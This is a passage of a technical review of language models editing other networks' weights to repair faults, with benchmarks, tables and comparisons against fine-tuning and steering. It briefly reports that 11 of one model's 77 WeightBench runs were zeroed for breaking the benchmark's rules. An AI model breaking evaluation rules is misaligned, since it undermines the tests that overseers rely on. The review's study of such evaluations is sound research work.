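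The other repair involved a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip on the ground. A policy trained with PPO never succeeded in 256 episodes. Astra received the network's roughly 172,000 weights as plain numbers and a recording of one failed episode, but had no access to Python. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. This result comes from one edit to one policy.

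Diagnosis was harder when the fault was in how a language model treats people. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to identify a sycophantic version of Gemma 3, one that flatters its users, from the weights alone. Astra failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the model's attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs it was given. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that Astra can find such a fault. Astra didn't try to repair the fault.

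### A linear program and a steering vector

The post describes Astra as reading and writing weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post combines two quite different methods. The only networks Astra handled from raw numbers alone were small ones of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, such as the car policy. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to analyze the weights, and for the Qwen repair it also ran the model repeatedly. Success with one method is little evidence of success with the other. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that a skilled human researcher could do all of these tasks. In the experiment where Astra identified games from the weights, for example, the inputs had labels such as "agent", and three lines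 of Python were enough to show where on the board the player moves.

Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimization method. Finding u had taken Astra 15 minutes, while finding v had taken about eight hours. A good v should push looping tokens away from u and leave productive tokens alone. Since the push is v · h, both requirements are linear:

minimize Σ|vⱼ|, subject to

v · h ≤ −δ for looping tokens

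|v · h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In practice no v meets every condition, so Barry penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Minimizing the sum of absolute values sets most entries to zero, so the calculation also selects which columns to edit. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute.

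| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program with a u from Qwen's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. Its condition on productive tokens also explicitly requires locality, which Astra's formula does not. For the last row, a simple repetition detector labeled the tokens in Qwen's answers as looping or productive, so no language model had to write example texts.

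However, both versions keep the two layers Astra chose and its idea of subtracting an average for productive text from an average for looping text. Barry's result therefore makes the long search for v look unnecessary, but the diagnosis was still needed.

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) that the edit is a form of activation steering. Unlike basic steering, it adds an amount of u that varies with the input, but extra code could add the same amount while the model runs. The researchers improved the repair by training v instead of calculating it from the columns. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect.

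The equivalence doesn't make the repair less useful. The amount of steering depends linearly on the MLP's hidden activations, so a change to W can reproduce the steering exactly and make it permanent. But the equivalence weakens the claim that Astra found a new way to improve networks. ZhiW and colleagues also report that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra didn't discover the fault unaided. They credit Astra with choosing to build u from short artificial texts, which they found substantially more effective than using Qwen's own answers. In Barry's experiment, the difference was only about four points on the mathematics tests. The two studies chose v differently, which may explain why their results disagree.

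A more practical objection is that the tests used sampling settings that Qwen's developers warn make the model prone to loops. These settings control how a model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. Maier points out that the post does not compare the repair with changing the settings, or with removing a direction by an existing interpretability method. Changing a setting is easy and cannot damage the weights. The gain of 40 points on MATH-500 was measured under settings known to cause the fault, so a user with better settings might gain much less.

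Barry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rebuilt the edited model from the published logs, reran the evaluation and got measurements close to the original ones. Astra confirmed the problem, built a test for it, chose the layers and found an effective edit within about ten hours, without a person directing the steps. Honnibal thinks a human engineer could have done the same, but that models from a year or two earlier would have failed every task in the post.

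### Forty-two networks with planted bugs

To measure how often a language model finds a fault without any hints, Faro and colleagues planted bugs in 42 public networks ranging from about 1 million to 230 million parameters. Seventeen of the networks process language, 13 classify images, and the rest do other tasks, such as recognizing speech or estimating depth.

An AI agent placed two or three bugs in each network, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs delete nothing. They move, reorder or change the sign of weights, so an exact repair is always possible. In a small digit classifier that Faro and colleagues use as an illustration, six units respond to mirror images of the strokes they should detect, and the next layer reads the outputs of those six units in the wrong order. Each problem had to meet three conditions:

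- The changed weights look like normal trained weights.
- Workarounds, such as deleting the damaged part or refitting a layer, recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing any one bug recovers less than 20%.
- The agent that planted the bugs can restore about 100% of the performance with the tools and time that the solver will have.

The solver, another AI agent, has 25 minutes of working time and 50 forward runs. It may change up to 3% of the weights, but may not use gradients or train on the example data. Nobody tells it that the network has been damaged. It sees the network's current score and a higher score, supposedly from another network with the same architecture. Afterwards, a separate program measures the result on hidden test data:

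recovery = (repaired score − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score)

A repair that makes the network worse has a negative recovery. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved if recovery reaches 75%. They tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% |
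| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra, which repaired Qwen, came third. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one of the 42 problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, solved 30 or 31. Eleven of the problems went unsolved.

Most agents found at least one bug but failed to complete the repair. Thirteen of the 19 models edited a damaged weight or correctly named a damaged layer in at least two-thirds of their trials. The usual mistake was undoing a correct edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not improved the score because the remaining bugs kept the network from working. The two GPT-6.2 models kept about half of the correct edits that did not immediately improve the score, while most others kept a quarter to a third.

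One text classifier had two bugs, and fixing only one did not change its score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both fixed one of them. Fable undid its edit when the score didn't change, but Astra kept its own because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem. An agent therefore needs some idea of what a correct mechanism looks like, because it may undo a correct edit if it relies on the score alone.

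Agents also tended to address symptoms rather than the underlying fault. Depending on the model, 6–26% of their hypotheses were that the output was poorly calibrated and needed refitting, and only 1–11% of those were right. The most successful models more often compared the network before and after an edit on the same examples, or switched off a component to check whether the fault was there.

The models did much better with more time. On nine of the problems, Faro and colleagues gave three models two hours instead of 25 minutes, with up to 1,000 forward runs. Average recovery rose from 25% to 83% for Gemini 4 Neon, from 50% to 65% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 27% to 58% for Claude Opus 5.5. Neon's typical trial used only 93 runs, so trying more edits at random doesn't explain its gain. The main results therefore measure speed as well as ability, and probably understate what these models could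 do in a real repair.

In another way, the benchmark is easier than real repair. Somebody scrambled a working network, so the solution is to put its parts back where they were. A model that learned a shortcut from its training data has no earlier correct version to restore. The benchmark also guarantees that changing at most 3% of the weights will fix the network, while a real fault may not have such a small fix.

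### Repairs that damage other abilities

Faro and colleagues score each network only on its main task. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, also penalize harm to other abilities. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, 13 of them repairs, on networks with up to 7 billion parameters. The score for each task is

score = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the improvement as a share of the possible improvement, D is the drop in performance on other tests, u is the share of the editing budget used, and c is the share of the computing budget used. A drop of 10% on other tests reduces the score by a fifth, while using either budget in full reduces it by a tenth.

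On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 on average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.38 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.30. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57, but it skipped the four tasks that involve reasoning loops, which were difficult for the other models. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet on one, while Haiku and DeepSeek v4-flash scored zero on all four.

Marasini and colleagues report that the models mostly failed to fix the intended behavior without damaging general abilities. They publish only combined scores, so it's unclear how many points each model lost to side effects and how many to failed repairs. Some low scores have other causes. The benchmark restricts forward runs more tightly than Takehi and colleagues did, and it gives zero to any run that an automatic check flags for breaking the rules, which happened in 11 of Opus's 77 runs. For half of the tasks, the reference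 solution also uses methods that the agents aren't allowed to use, such as gradient fitting. Still, the warning about side effects matters, because an agent that sees only one score has no reason to protect abilities which that score doesn't measure.

Another group of tasks tests whether a model can recognize that a repair is impossible. The failure on Gemma 3 suggests that an edit can release a blocked ability but is unlikely to create a missing one. When asked to tell blocked abilities from missing ones, the Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. A model asked for an impossible repair is therefore likely to attempt it instead of warning the user.

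### Keeping the program that made the edit

Astra's output is a set of changed numbers that fit one network. The researchers behind *WeightCode* treat the program that calculates those numbers as the thing to keep. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program p that takes the weights W and some information I about the desired behavior, such as a rule or 64 labeled images, and returns new weights:

W′ = p(W, I)

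While writing the edit, Claude can examine the network and test up to eight candidate versions. Each test measures the number of new cases the edit fixes minus the number it breaks, and does the same for the old cases. The system discards any candidate whose net loss on the old cases exceeds a small limit, for example 20 of 4,000 images, and keeps the remaining candidate with the highest total.

Some of the resulting edits are easy to understand. For example, a transformer that turned written commands into actions had learned "jump" only on its own and couldn't combine it with other words. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and added weights for the jumping action. These edits changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on combined commands from 0% to 99.8%.

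Another program made a small image classifier more resistant to random noise in its input. Noise shifted the network's internal activations in a consistent direction d. Subtracting that shift from every input would have harmed clean images, just as projecting out the golf direction harmed tennis. The program therefore found MLP units that did almost nothing on clean images and turned pairs of them into a gate:

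g(z) = GELU(k(d · z − t)) − GELU(k(d · z − t) − K)

GELU is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The gate stays near 0 while d · z is below the threshold t, then rises and levels off near K. When it opens, the units subtract the shift that the program measured. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing all the gates returned accuracy to its original level, and forcing them to stay open lowered accuracy on clean images by five percentage points. The gates successfully provide the on-off condition that a linear weight edit can't.

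Claude also benefited from access to the network. In tests on this classifier, the programs it wrote with full access gained 31.75 points under noise and 17.98 under reduced contrast. When it had the same examples and tests but couldn't see any weight values or network outputs, the gains were 10.78 and 11.18 points.

Rerunning the program can repair another network of the same architecture without involving Claude. The program repeats its measurements and calculates a new edit, using labeled examples for that network. On five classifiers trained from different random starts, ten programs kept 83–110% of their original gains on average. The location of an edit could change between networks, as when the noise program placed its gates in blocks 2, 3 and 6 of one network instead of 2, 4 and 6. Copying the original weight changes to these classifiers didn't help, with average effects ranging from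 a loss of 1.42 points to a gain of 0.01. Matching the units of the two networks first made little difference. Copying did work between networks that started from the same pretrained weights, where it kept 96% and 87% of the gain from rerunning the program, so it is a reasonable option for several fine-tuned versions of one model.

### Training vision models that are easier to edit

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, change how a network is trained so that a language model can edit it more easily. They asked language models to move a type of image from one class to another, or to correct a group of wrong predictions. The language model receives five to eight examples labeled with the desired class and 64 others whose predictions should stay the same, but it never sees the pictures themselves. It can run the network up to 20 times,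 read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits.

In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always edited the final layer, which turns features into class scores. Edit-Ready Training, the method that Ropinski and Kranz propose, rehearses such edits. At each training step, it compares the average features of a few example images with those of other images and gets a direction d. It then calculates a temporary final layer:

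W′ = W₀ + βd(t, y)

Here W₀ is the current layer's weight matrix, in some cases with each row's component along d removed, and d(t, y) is a matrix with d in the row for the new class t, −d in the row for the old class y, and zeros elsewhere. The strength β is just large enough that the network favors the new class by a fixed margin on the examples. The training objective penalizes the network if the temporary edit fails on new images of the same type or changes predictions for unrelated images. Gradient descent then adjusts all the original weights, and the method discards the temporary edit. This training should give each type of image features that a small edit can separate from the rest.

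The table shows net scores on new images for two tasks where standard networks were hard to edit. The net score reflects both the success of an edit and its side effects. The editor had to correct confused classes in Entity-30, a set of photos in 30 classes, and move a bird species to the other class in Waterbirds.

| Editor and task | Standard training | Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Entity-30 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
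| Claude Opus 5.5, Entity-30 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Waterbirds | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Waterbirds | 0.33 | 0.76 |

On four of the nine combinations of task and network, standard networks were already easy to edit, and special training added little on average. The method mainly prepares a network for edits to its final layer, so it would be less likely to help with a fault like Qwen's loops, which Astra repaired in the middle of the model. The owner also has to train for editing before the fault appears. This training could be added to an existing model, since the networks in these experiments all started from ordinary pretrained weights.

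## Side effects, and how these repairs compare with fine-tuning and steering

An edit can appear to change only its target in the readable form and still disturb features that overlap with it, as removing the golf direction disturbed the tennis feature. How much it disturbs them depends on the overlap between the directions and the size of the edit.

Take two features whose directions e₁ and e₂ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. An input that contains only the second feature has the activation e₂, and a later layer that looks for this feature gets a reading of e₂ · e₂ = 1. Now somebody removes the first feature by projecting out e₁. Since e₂ has a component of 0.3 along e₁, the activation becomes e₂ − 0.3e₁, and the reading on the second feature falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. For an edit of strength α and a cosine of c, the reading is

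1 − αc²

Pushing six times as hard therefore leaves 1 − 6 × 0.09 = 0.46. (Astra's loop repair used α = 6, but only on a few columns, which limits the damage.)

| Strength of the edit | Reading on the first feature | Reading on the second | Second, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| α = 6 | −1.5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The last column includes layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard length before the next layer. If the residual stream contained nothing else, rescaling would undo some of the damage from the mild edit but worsen that from the strong edit, which adds a large −e₁ component to the vector. Nonlinear layers can then turn a partial loss into a complete one. For example, a neuron that activates only at readings of at least 0.5 still works at 0.91 but switches off at 0.46.

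A cosine of 0.3 is high for unrelated features. Two random directions in a stream of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so even α = 6 lowers the second feature's reading by only about 0.6%. The edit mostly damages features that resemble the target, and a test on randomly chosen text can easily miss this damage.

### Where researchers look for damage

The most direct test for side effects uses neighboring prompts. For example, after changing the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a researcher asks the model about other French actors. Many locality tests use more distant questions. In one example from Yang and colleagues' test set, the edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and the locality question is when a clock tower in London was built. That is close to testing a random direction. A method can also get a perfect locality score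 while making almost no successful corrections. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added memory, left every unrelated answer unchanged after 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, but only 1.5% of its corrections worked.

Benchmarks on unrelated tasks can detect a wider range of side effects. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses five, on common sense, trivia, predicting words from context, exam questions and programming. But an average over thousands of questions hides damage confined to a narrow topic. If an edit ruins a topic that accounts for one question in a thousand, the average drops by at most 0.1 percentage points.

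Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity quickly reveals a broken model but misses the loss of a particular skill. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had Gemini 4 Argon edit a small model to perform one task. Across 16 such edits, average perplexity rose only from 17.3 to 17.8, but accuracy on five other tasks fell by 13 points on average. Two of the edits changed only 4,478 parameters, so counting changed weights can't replace testing.

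Finally, some behavior outside the edited prompt should change. If an edit changes Darrieux's first language to English in the model, the model should also answer "false" when asked whether her first language was French. A locality test that included this question would count the correct answer as damage.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Researchers have studied side effects longest in knowledge editing. Its best-known methods start from a readable fact, but they don't extract it from the network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the recipe these methods share. Causal tracing, which changes activations to see which ones restore or redirect an answer, picks out a token and a layer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name. Let k be the activation that enters the chosen weight matrix W at that token. Gradient descent finds the output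 m that would make the model give the new answer, and the method then solves for a weight change Δ:

minimize Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖

The first sum covers the facts to change. The second covers a sample of other text, for which mⱼ reflects what the model already does, and λ sets the importance of this second sum.

ROME (2022) changes one fact with a rank-one update. MEMIT (2023) changes many facts at once and spreads the update over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) protects other knowledge more strictly by confining the change to input directions that a large sample of ordinary text hardly uses. Overlap between keys is a problem for all three. If keys have length 1, the simplest update that fully corrects the output for k₁ also applies 30% of that correction to any key whose cosine with k₁ is 0.3.

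### "English" and "not English"

Changing a fact in a model should also change what follows from it, which researchers call ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark for these effects in 2023 and found that editing methods often changed the fact without updating its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An ICLR Blogposts article draws a related distinction between rewriting one fact and shifting a whole relation, such as that between countries and their capitals.

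In later tests, edited models failed on much simpler questions. Liu and colleagues applied 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then asked the edited model to complete sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also taught the models negated facts. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edit's target answer, which is "English" in the Darrieux example.

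| Facts and method | Taught "is English", asked "is" | Taught "is English", asked "is not" | Taught "is not English", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| Multi-CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact, MEMIT | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| Wiki-CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

On the first set of facts, the edits mostly link a name to a word, regardless of the words in between. Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that all nine methods fail on all four of their datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, the models rarely gave the target answer to a negated question, though they did confuse the negated and plain forms when the taught fact contained the "not". Some of the failure may come from a general weakness with negation, since an unedited model might also complete "is not" with the true language.

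Their other test, in which they asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false, is harder to explain away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, completed the original sentence correctly 93.4% of the time but judged the same statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the old fact probably still determines many of these answers.

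### A thousand corrections in a row

A single edit usually does little measurable harm. Yang and colleagues found good locality after single edits, then applied 1,000 edits to each model in sequence. The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat answering freely. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE, like GRACE, keeps edits in an added memory.

| | Corrections that work after a single edit | Corrections that work after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
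|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT destroyed the model. Fine-tuning kept most of the corrections but lost nearly everything else. When Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, the first batch of corrections worked well initially but deteriorated with each later batch, and new corrections also became less effective.

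How researchers apply the edits makes a large difference. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 corrections at once, but even then fewer than 30% of them worked. Liu and colleagues applied theirs in batches of 100 and added earlier corrections to the knowledge that each new batch had to preserve, a technique from AlphaEdit. After 2,000 edits with any of the nine methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still gave the expected answer to 95–98% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts. That test checks only for the expected answer tokens, so it is easier to pass than one that judges a free answer, but the models clearly had not collapsed.

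Letting an edited model answer at full length reveals damage that shorter tests miss. Yang and colleagues tested FT-M's corrections to Llama-3-8B with a plain question as the prompt. The corrections were 100% successful when they cut off the output at the length of the right answer, but only 20.2% successful when they let the model continue until it stopped on its own. Edited models repeated the answer or went on to contradict it. One correctly answered "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

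Some later work has adopted stricter tests. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* counts an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens contain the new answer and omit the old one. *EtCon* (2025) has the model reason step by step and uses another language model to judge the complete answer. But according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), many researchers still feed the model the correct answer while testing it, and even judging the full answer doesn't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the network.

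Edits also affect how well a network handles unusual inputs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, edited image classifiers and tested them on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. Every editing method reduced robustness, but methods that changed only a small part of the network could preserve more of it on the original task. They also tried partial edits by mixing the old weights W with the edited weights W′:

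W_mixed = (1 − α)W + αW′

As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and accuracy on the original task fell. Anyone with both sets of weights can therefore choose α to balance the two tasks without retraining.

### Finding a fact is not finding the place to edit it

ROME's designers used causal tracing to justify editing particular layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning by tracing many facts through a language model, editing each fact at different layers, and comparing the results. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Which layer they edited was a far better predictor. The relationship between tracing and editing success remained weak in versions of the editing task that resembled tracing more closely.

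Tracing identifies the activations that carry the old answer, but an edit succeeds at any layer that can detect the subject and outweigh that answer. For example, several layers might together add 7 units of evidence for "French", with the sixth layer contributing the most. An edit at the ninth layer that adds 10 units for "English" would change the answer without changing the sixth layer. It would also leave all the evidence for "French" in place, which would explain why a model can complete a sentence with the new answer and still judge the new fact false.

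Diagnosis can still help with other kinds of fault. In the smallest version of the particle-physics model, editing the attention heads that caused the fault removed most of it. But locating a fault only suggests an edit, and somebody still has to test that edit.

### Sparse features against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with methods that need no dictionary. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, and tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and make the model include it in its answers.

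The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, steers with the difference between two average activations, which is also how Astra found the looping direction. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

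| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Features chosen with labeled examples were much better for detection but slightly worse for steering. Hase and colleagues had found the same gap between locating something and controlling it. With every method, stronger steering also made the model follow instructions less well.

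AxBench used automatic feature labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags people had given Stack Exchange posts. They also kept only features that scored well on an estimate of steering ability, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the forums, the features came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting remained better.

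Bad labels therefore explain part of the poor result, but the comparison with LoRA gives the features an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen selected at most 50 matches per forum, often on simple topics such as baseball. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, so the two methods were not tested on the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

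Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders in March 2025. In its tests, linear classifiers trained directly on the activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse features, including on types of data not seen in training. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

None of these tests involves a repair. AxBench measures how well a method can add a concept, whereas a repair usually has to remove or correct something. DeepMind's test concerned detection. On erasing knowledge, a task closer to repair, methods that use sparse features have done better than methods without them on some models and worse on others. Still, the tests give reason to doubt that editing a readable feature is always a good way to control behavior.

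### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, found a way to isolate a behavior in the weights without reading them. They fine-tune a model θ₀ on answers that show a trait such as sycophancy, which gives θ₊, and fine-tune it separately on answers that show the opposite, which gives θ₋. The difference is

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting a multiple of w from the model's weights should reduce the trait, and adding one should strengthen it. Both rounds of training also teach the model things unrelated to the trait, such as the format of the answers, and subtracting one weight change from the other removes this shared part. If the two changes are s + b and s − b, where s is the shared part, the difference is 2b.

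This often worked on a wider range of new inputs than activation steering, and had a stronger effect before general abilities declined. On questions unlike the training examples, it was better at changing what a sycophantic model said, while activation steering mostly changed the model's tone. It could also reduce sycophancy that a model had picked up during fine-tuning for another task, and kept most of the gains on that task.

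Fierro and Roger compared the method with only one kind of activation steering, and mostly looked for side effects with narrow multiple-choice questions. Even so, it is a strong competitor to repairs made through readable features. Someone has to describe the unwanted behavior and its opposite, but nobody has to understand how the network produces either.

### Language-model editors against LoRA

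In November 2026, Skianis and Likas ran the most direct comparison between weight-space programming and fine-tuning. They gave four language models the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving antonyms, translating words into French or adding 7 to a number. Each language model had to edit the weights so that Qwen performed the task without examples in the prompt. It could run Qwen 50 times but could not use gradients. The fine-tuning baselines trained on the same 16 examples.

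The editors usually started by measuring how putting examples in the prompt shifted the residual stream, and called the average shift v. In the sparsest edits, they then repurposed a nearly inactive MLP unit by setting its input weights to respond to a direction k, which detects the prompt's format. For an input x, the unit adds the full v when k · x is about 1, and roughly (k · x)²v for smaller values. An input with k · x = 0.3 therefore receives about 9% of v, compared with 30% from a linear edit.

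The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, with three different sets of examples for each task. "All runs" includes runs in which the editor ran out of time or was interrupted, and in those cases the model was scored as the editor left it. The last three columns cover only finished runs.

| | Finished runs | All runs | Question-and-answer wording | Drop on other tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
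| Unedited, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 12.8% | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 13.4% | 6.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 16.0% | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 31.1% | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 12.6 | 18.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 11.1 | 17.5 |

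Finished edits matched fine-tuning, with no statistically significant differences after correction for the number of comparisons. Opus 5.5 scored below fine-tuning when its four unfinished runs were included. Some edits had fewer side effects than LoRA, but all did far worse when the prompt was worded differently, because k detects the original wording. When Astra was told that four wordings would count, its accuracy on the question-and-answer wording rose to 84.7%. On five other wordings that no editor had seen, these broader edits scored 20.9%, within the fine-tuned models' range of 17–30%. Putting examples in the prompt scored 79.9%.

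The editors also had an advantage because a language model that recognizes the task as "antonyms" can write more antonyms. Half of the 69 runs that Skianis and Likas checked contained extra examples of this kind, typically 72, and across the runs these covered from none to 98% of the hidden test inputs for a task. When LoRA received the extra examples too, it reached 90.7%. Limited to the original 16 examples, Gemini reached 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, while the fine-tuning methods scored 86.5–88.2%. Astra's accuracy on adding 7 fell from 100% to 55% because it could no longer generate its own sums.

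On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini completed six of seven edits. Those six averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA on the same tasks.

| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Roman numerals | 100% | 98.7% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| Number of letters in a word | 100% | 52.8% |
| Last letter of a word | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Pig Latin | 51.4% | 25.4% |
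| Converting variable names (unfinished) | 90.9% | 100% |

Including the unfinished edit narrows the gap from 16.7 points to 12.9. Nearly all of the gap comes from the three spelling tasks. For word length, Gemini counted the letters in every token in the model's vocabulary and wrote the counts into the weights. LoRA had little chance of learning those counts from sixteen examples. A fairer test would train LoRA on thousands of examples generated from the same spelling rules, but Skianis and Likas didn't run one. The comparison also uses only one editor and one set of examples per task.

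These edits were large; the one for word length changed 7.06 billion parameters, most of the model. On the 14-billion-parameter version, Gemini's unfinished edit for last letters scored 99.3% but raised perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000, so the model could do little besides name last letters. Across all the models, five of the 14 edits that changed more than 10 million parameters raised perplexity by more than 5%, while none of the 44 that changed fewer than 100,000 did.

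Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". The legibility is incomplete. Of 87 finished edits to the smallest Qwen model, 49 had a structure that could be read directly from the weights. Skianis and Likas applied the readable part alone in 47 of these, and it kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37. In five others, the readable unit was present but the accuracy came from the remaining changes, so a person who read only the unit would have approved the wrong explanation.

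### When a readable form is worth the trouble

If good examples of the right behavior are available, fine-tuning on them or putting them in the prompt is usually the better first choice. The evidence above gives little reason to expect that reading the network first will make the repair more accurate.

A readable form is more likely to help when the available examples can't separate the fault from the right behavior, as when every table in the training photos has a dog beside it. A person can then delete the misleading concept, as in SHIFT. Fine-tuning on photos without the shortcut worked better in the experiments with concept bottlenecks, but choosing those photos requires knowing what the shortcut is. AxBench doesn't test whether a method can reveal an unknown shortcut, and the supervised methods that beat sparse features there all need a person to name the concept in advance. It may therefore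 make sense to find the fault with sparse features and then repair it by other means, such as fine-tuning on new examples that exclude the shortcut.

The other case is when a person has to approve the change before anyone uses the model. A reviewer can't judge the 22 million altered weights of the LoRA repairs to Qwen2.5-0.5B by looking at them, and has to rely entirely on tests. With an edit of the form "when the prompt has this format, add this vector", the reviewer can ask before it is applied what else has that format, or which other features overlap with the vector. The answers would suggest which neighboring prompts to test. This is useful even if the repair is no more accurate than fine-tuning, provided that the part the reviewer reads is the part that changes the model's behavior.

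## Whether repairs survive further training

A repaired model is often trained further. Its owner may fine-tune it for a new task, and companies that download it may fine-tune it for their own customers. The new training examples usually don't involve the repaired behavior, so gradient descent changes the edited weights like any others whenever that reduces the error on those examples.

Suppose the bank uses difference write-back to repair the loan model from the first section. It then trains the postcode and phone-prefix weights on its old decisions, in which applicants from the area lost 2.1 points. Everyone from the area has both the postcode and the prefix, so the two weights receive the same gradient and change by the same amount.

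| | Postcode | Phone prefix | Points an applicant from the area loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.5 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
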